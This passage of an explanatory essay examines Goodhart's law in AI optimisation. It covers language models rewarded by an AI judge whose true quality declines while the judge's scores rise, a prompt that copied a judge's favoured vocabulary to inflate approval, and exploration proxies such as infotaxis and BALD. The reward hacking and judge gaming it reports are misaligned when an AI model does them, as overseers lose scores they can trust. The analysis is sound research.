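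Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a proxy failure in models rewarded by an AI judge for meeting a written list of criteria. A stronger judge, which was not used in training, graded the models every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's scores peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's scores had fallen 21.5 points from their peak by step 600. This fall shrank to 16.4 points when the researchers dropped a random half of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion could be exploited at every step. The stronger judge may also make errors, but a constant bias could not make its scores fall while the training judge's scores rose.

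How far one can safely optimise depends on how much the proxy's designer has learned about the goal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit on the achievable improvement that is proportional to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human preferences (or, in the experiments, a large model's preferences) behind the reward model and K is the permitted divergence. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has nothing left to gain and risks exploiting errors. The square root of log M grows very slowly, by only 40% between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The measured peaks followed this form closely over that range. For the smallest reward model, though, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well.

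Not every proxy has to produce the hump. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it an inevitable property of a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers, including best-of-n. But according to Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, their analysis also allows steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery, depending on the conditions. A proxy that scores every answer five points too high still ranks them correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Exploiting a proxy can also leave the true objective unchanged. In one case Wahi reports, a revised prompt that copied an AI judge's favoured vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, while precision at finding defects stayed the same.

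### Which exploration cases rise and fall

Exploration has no common measure of how hard an agent is optimising, and the exploration experiments each increased something different. Even for reward models, divergence from the initial policy is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning diverges much further than best-of-n for a similar improvement.

| What increased | Setting | Effect on the true objective |
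|---|---|---|
| Questions asked before opening boxes | Eight boxes | Better, then level, then worse |
| Number of steps planned ahead for information | N-step infotaxis | Better, then level or worse |
| Readings taken between moves | Odour search in simulated turbulence | Best at about one, then worse |
| Weight on information relative to capture | Pursuit of a persistent moving target | Better with a little, much worse with information alone |
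| Unlabelled points to choose from | BALD on a two-class problem | Worse |

The last row is the closest to best-of-n, since BALD also picks the top scorer from a pool. BALD's decline is probably extremal for the same reason as a reward model's. The hump in the turbulence experiments is weak evidence about accurate information, because it disappeared when the readings were independent.

The proxy also works at first in the noisy television problem, because the agent's largest prediction errors come from things it can still learn. Static becomes more attractive only as those errors shrink.

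Other agents go wrong immediately. Once the ring-world creature knows where the food is, its next jump is to the wrong site. A doctor who maximises information about the disease orders test P first, and the one-step robot begins by pressing the button. In these cases the proxy misranks the available actions from the start, and applying it less strictly only makes the agent's choices more random.

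Early stopping repairs the failure in the eight-box problem, where a searcher that stops asking after two questions does as well as possible. It can't help the creature in the ring world, which has no earlier, better policy to go back to. Likewise, a limit on divergence would protect the creature only if it began with a good policy.

### Short-sighted planning or a badly chosen objective?

A sceptic could argue that Goodhart's law isn't needed to explain these failures. On this view, some come from planning only one step ahead, which has long been a known weakness. In the others, the designer chose the wrong objective. Entropy never measured the distance to a prize, so the search could fail without any relationship between the two breaking down.

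Manheim and Garrabrant would probably include the short-sighted cases, since they list "myopic consideration of goals" among the machine-learning errors of this type. But a definition broad enough to cover every planning error would make the name less useful. A better reason to include these cases is that a longer horizon often fails to help. The ring-world creature already gathers as much information as possible with a horizon of one step, N-step infotaxis sometimes got slower with more planning, and the robot that plans its whole run still presses the button at the end.

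A longer horizon can even create the problem. If the search agent whose reward cuts losses to a tenth considers only the next search, it has no reason to choose one that confuses it, because that search earns −0.09. If it plans two searches ahead, it can expect to earn 0.92 for clearing up the confusion, so the pair is worth 0.83. Karwowski and colleagues also found that agents that cared more about distant rewards suffered slightly larger drops in true reward. The correlation was only 0.07, and it concerns discounting in randomly generated worlds rather than information seeking, but if short-sightedness were the main cause, we would expect the opposite.

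The objection that the objective was badly chosen is harder to answer, and it applies to reward models as well. It seems unfair in odour search, because a designer who compared infotaxis with policies that head more directly for the source would have had good reason to choose information gain. The proxy's faults appeared mainly at the extremes, such as very strong sources. Goodhart's law is useful here as a warning that a proxy can pass its tests and still fail when an agent pursues it harder or in new conditions.

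In the ring world and test P, working through a single decision shows that the most informative choice isn't the best one, without any increase in optimisation. "Badly chosen objective" is therefore the more accurate description of both.
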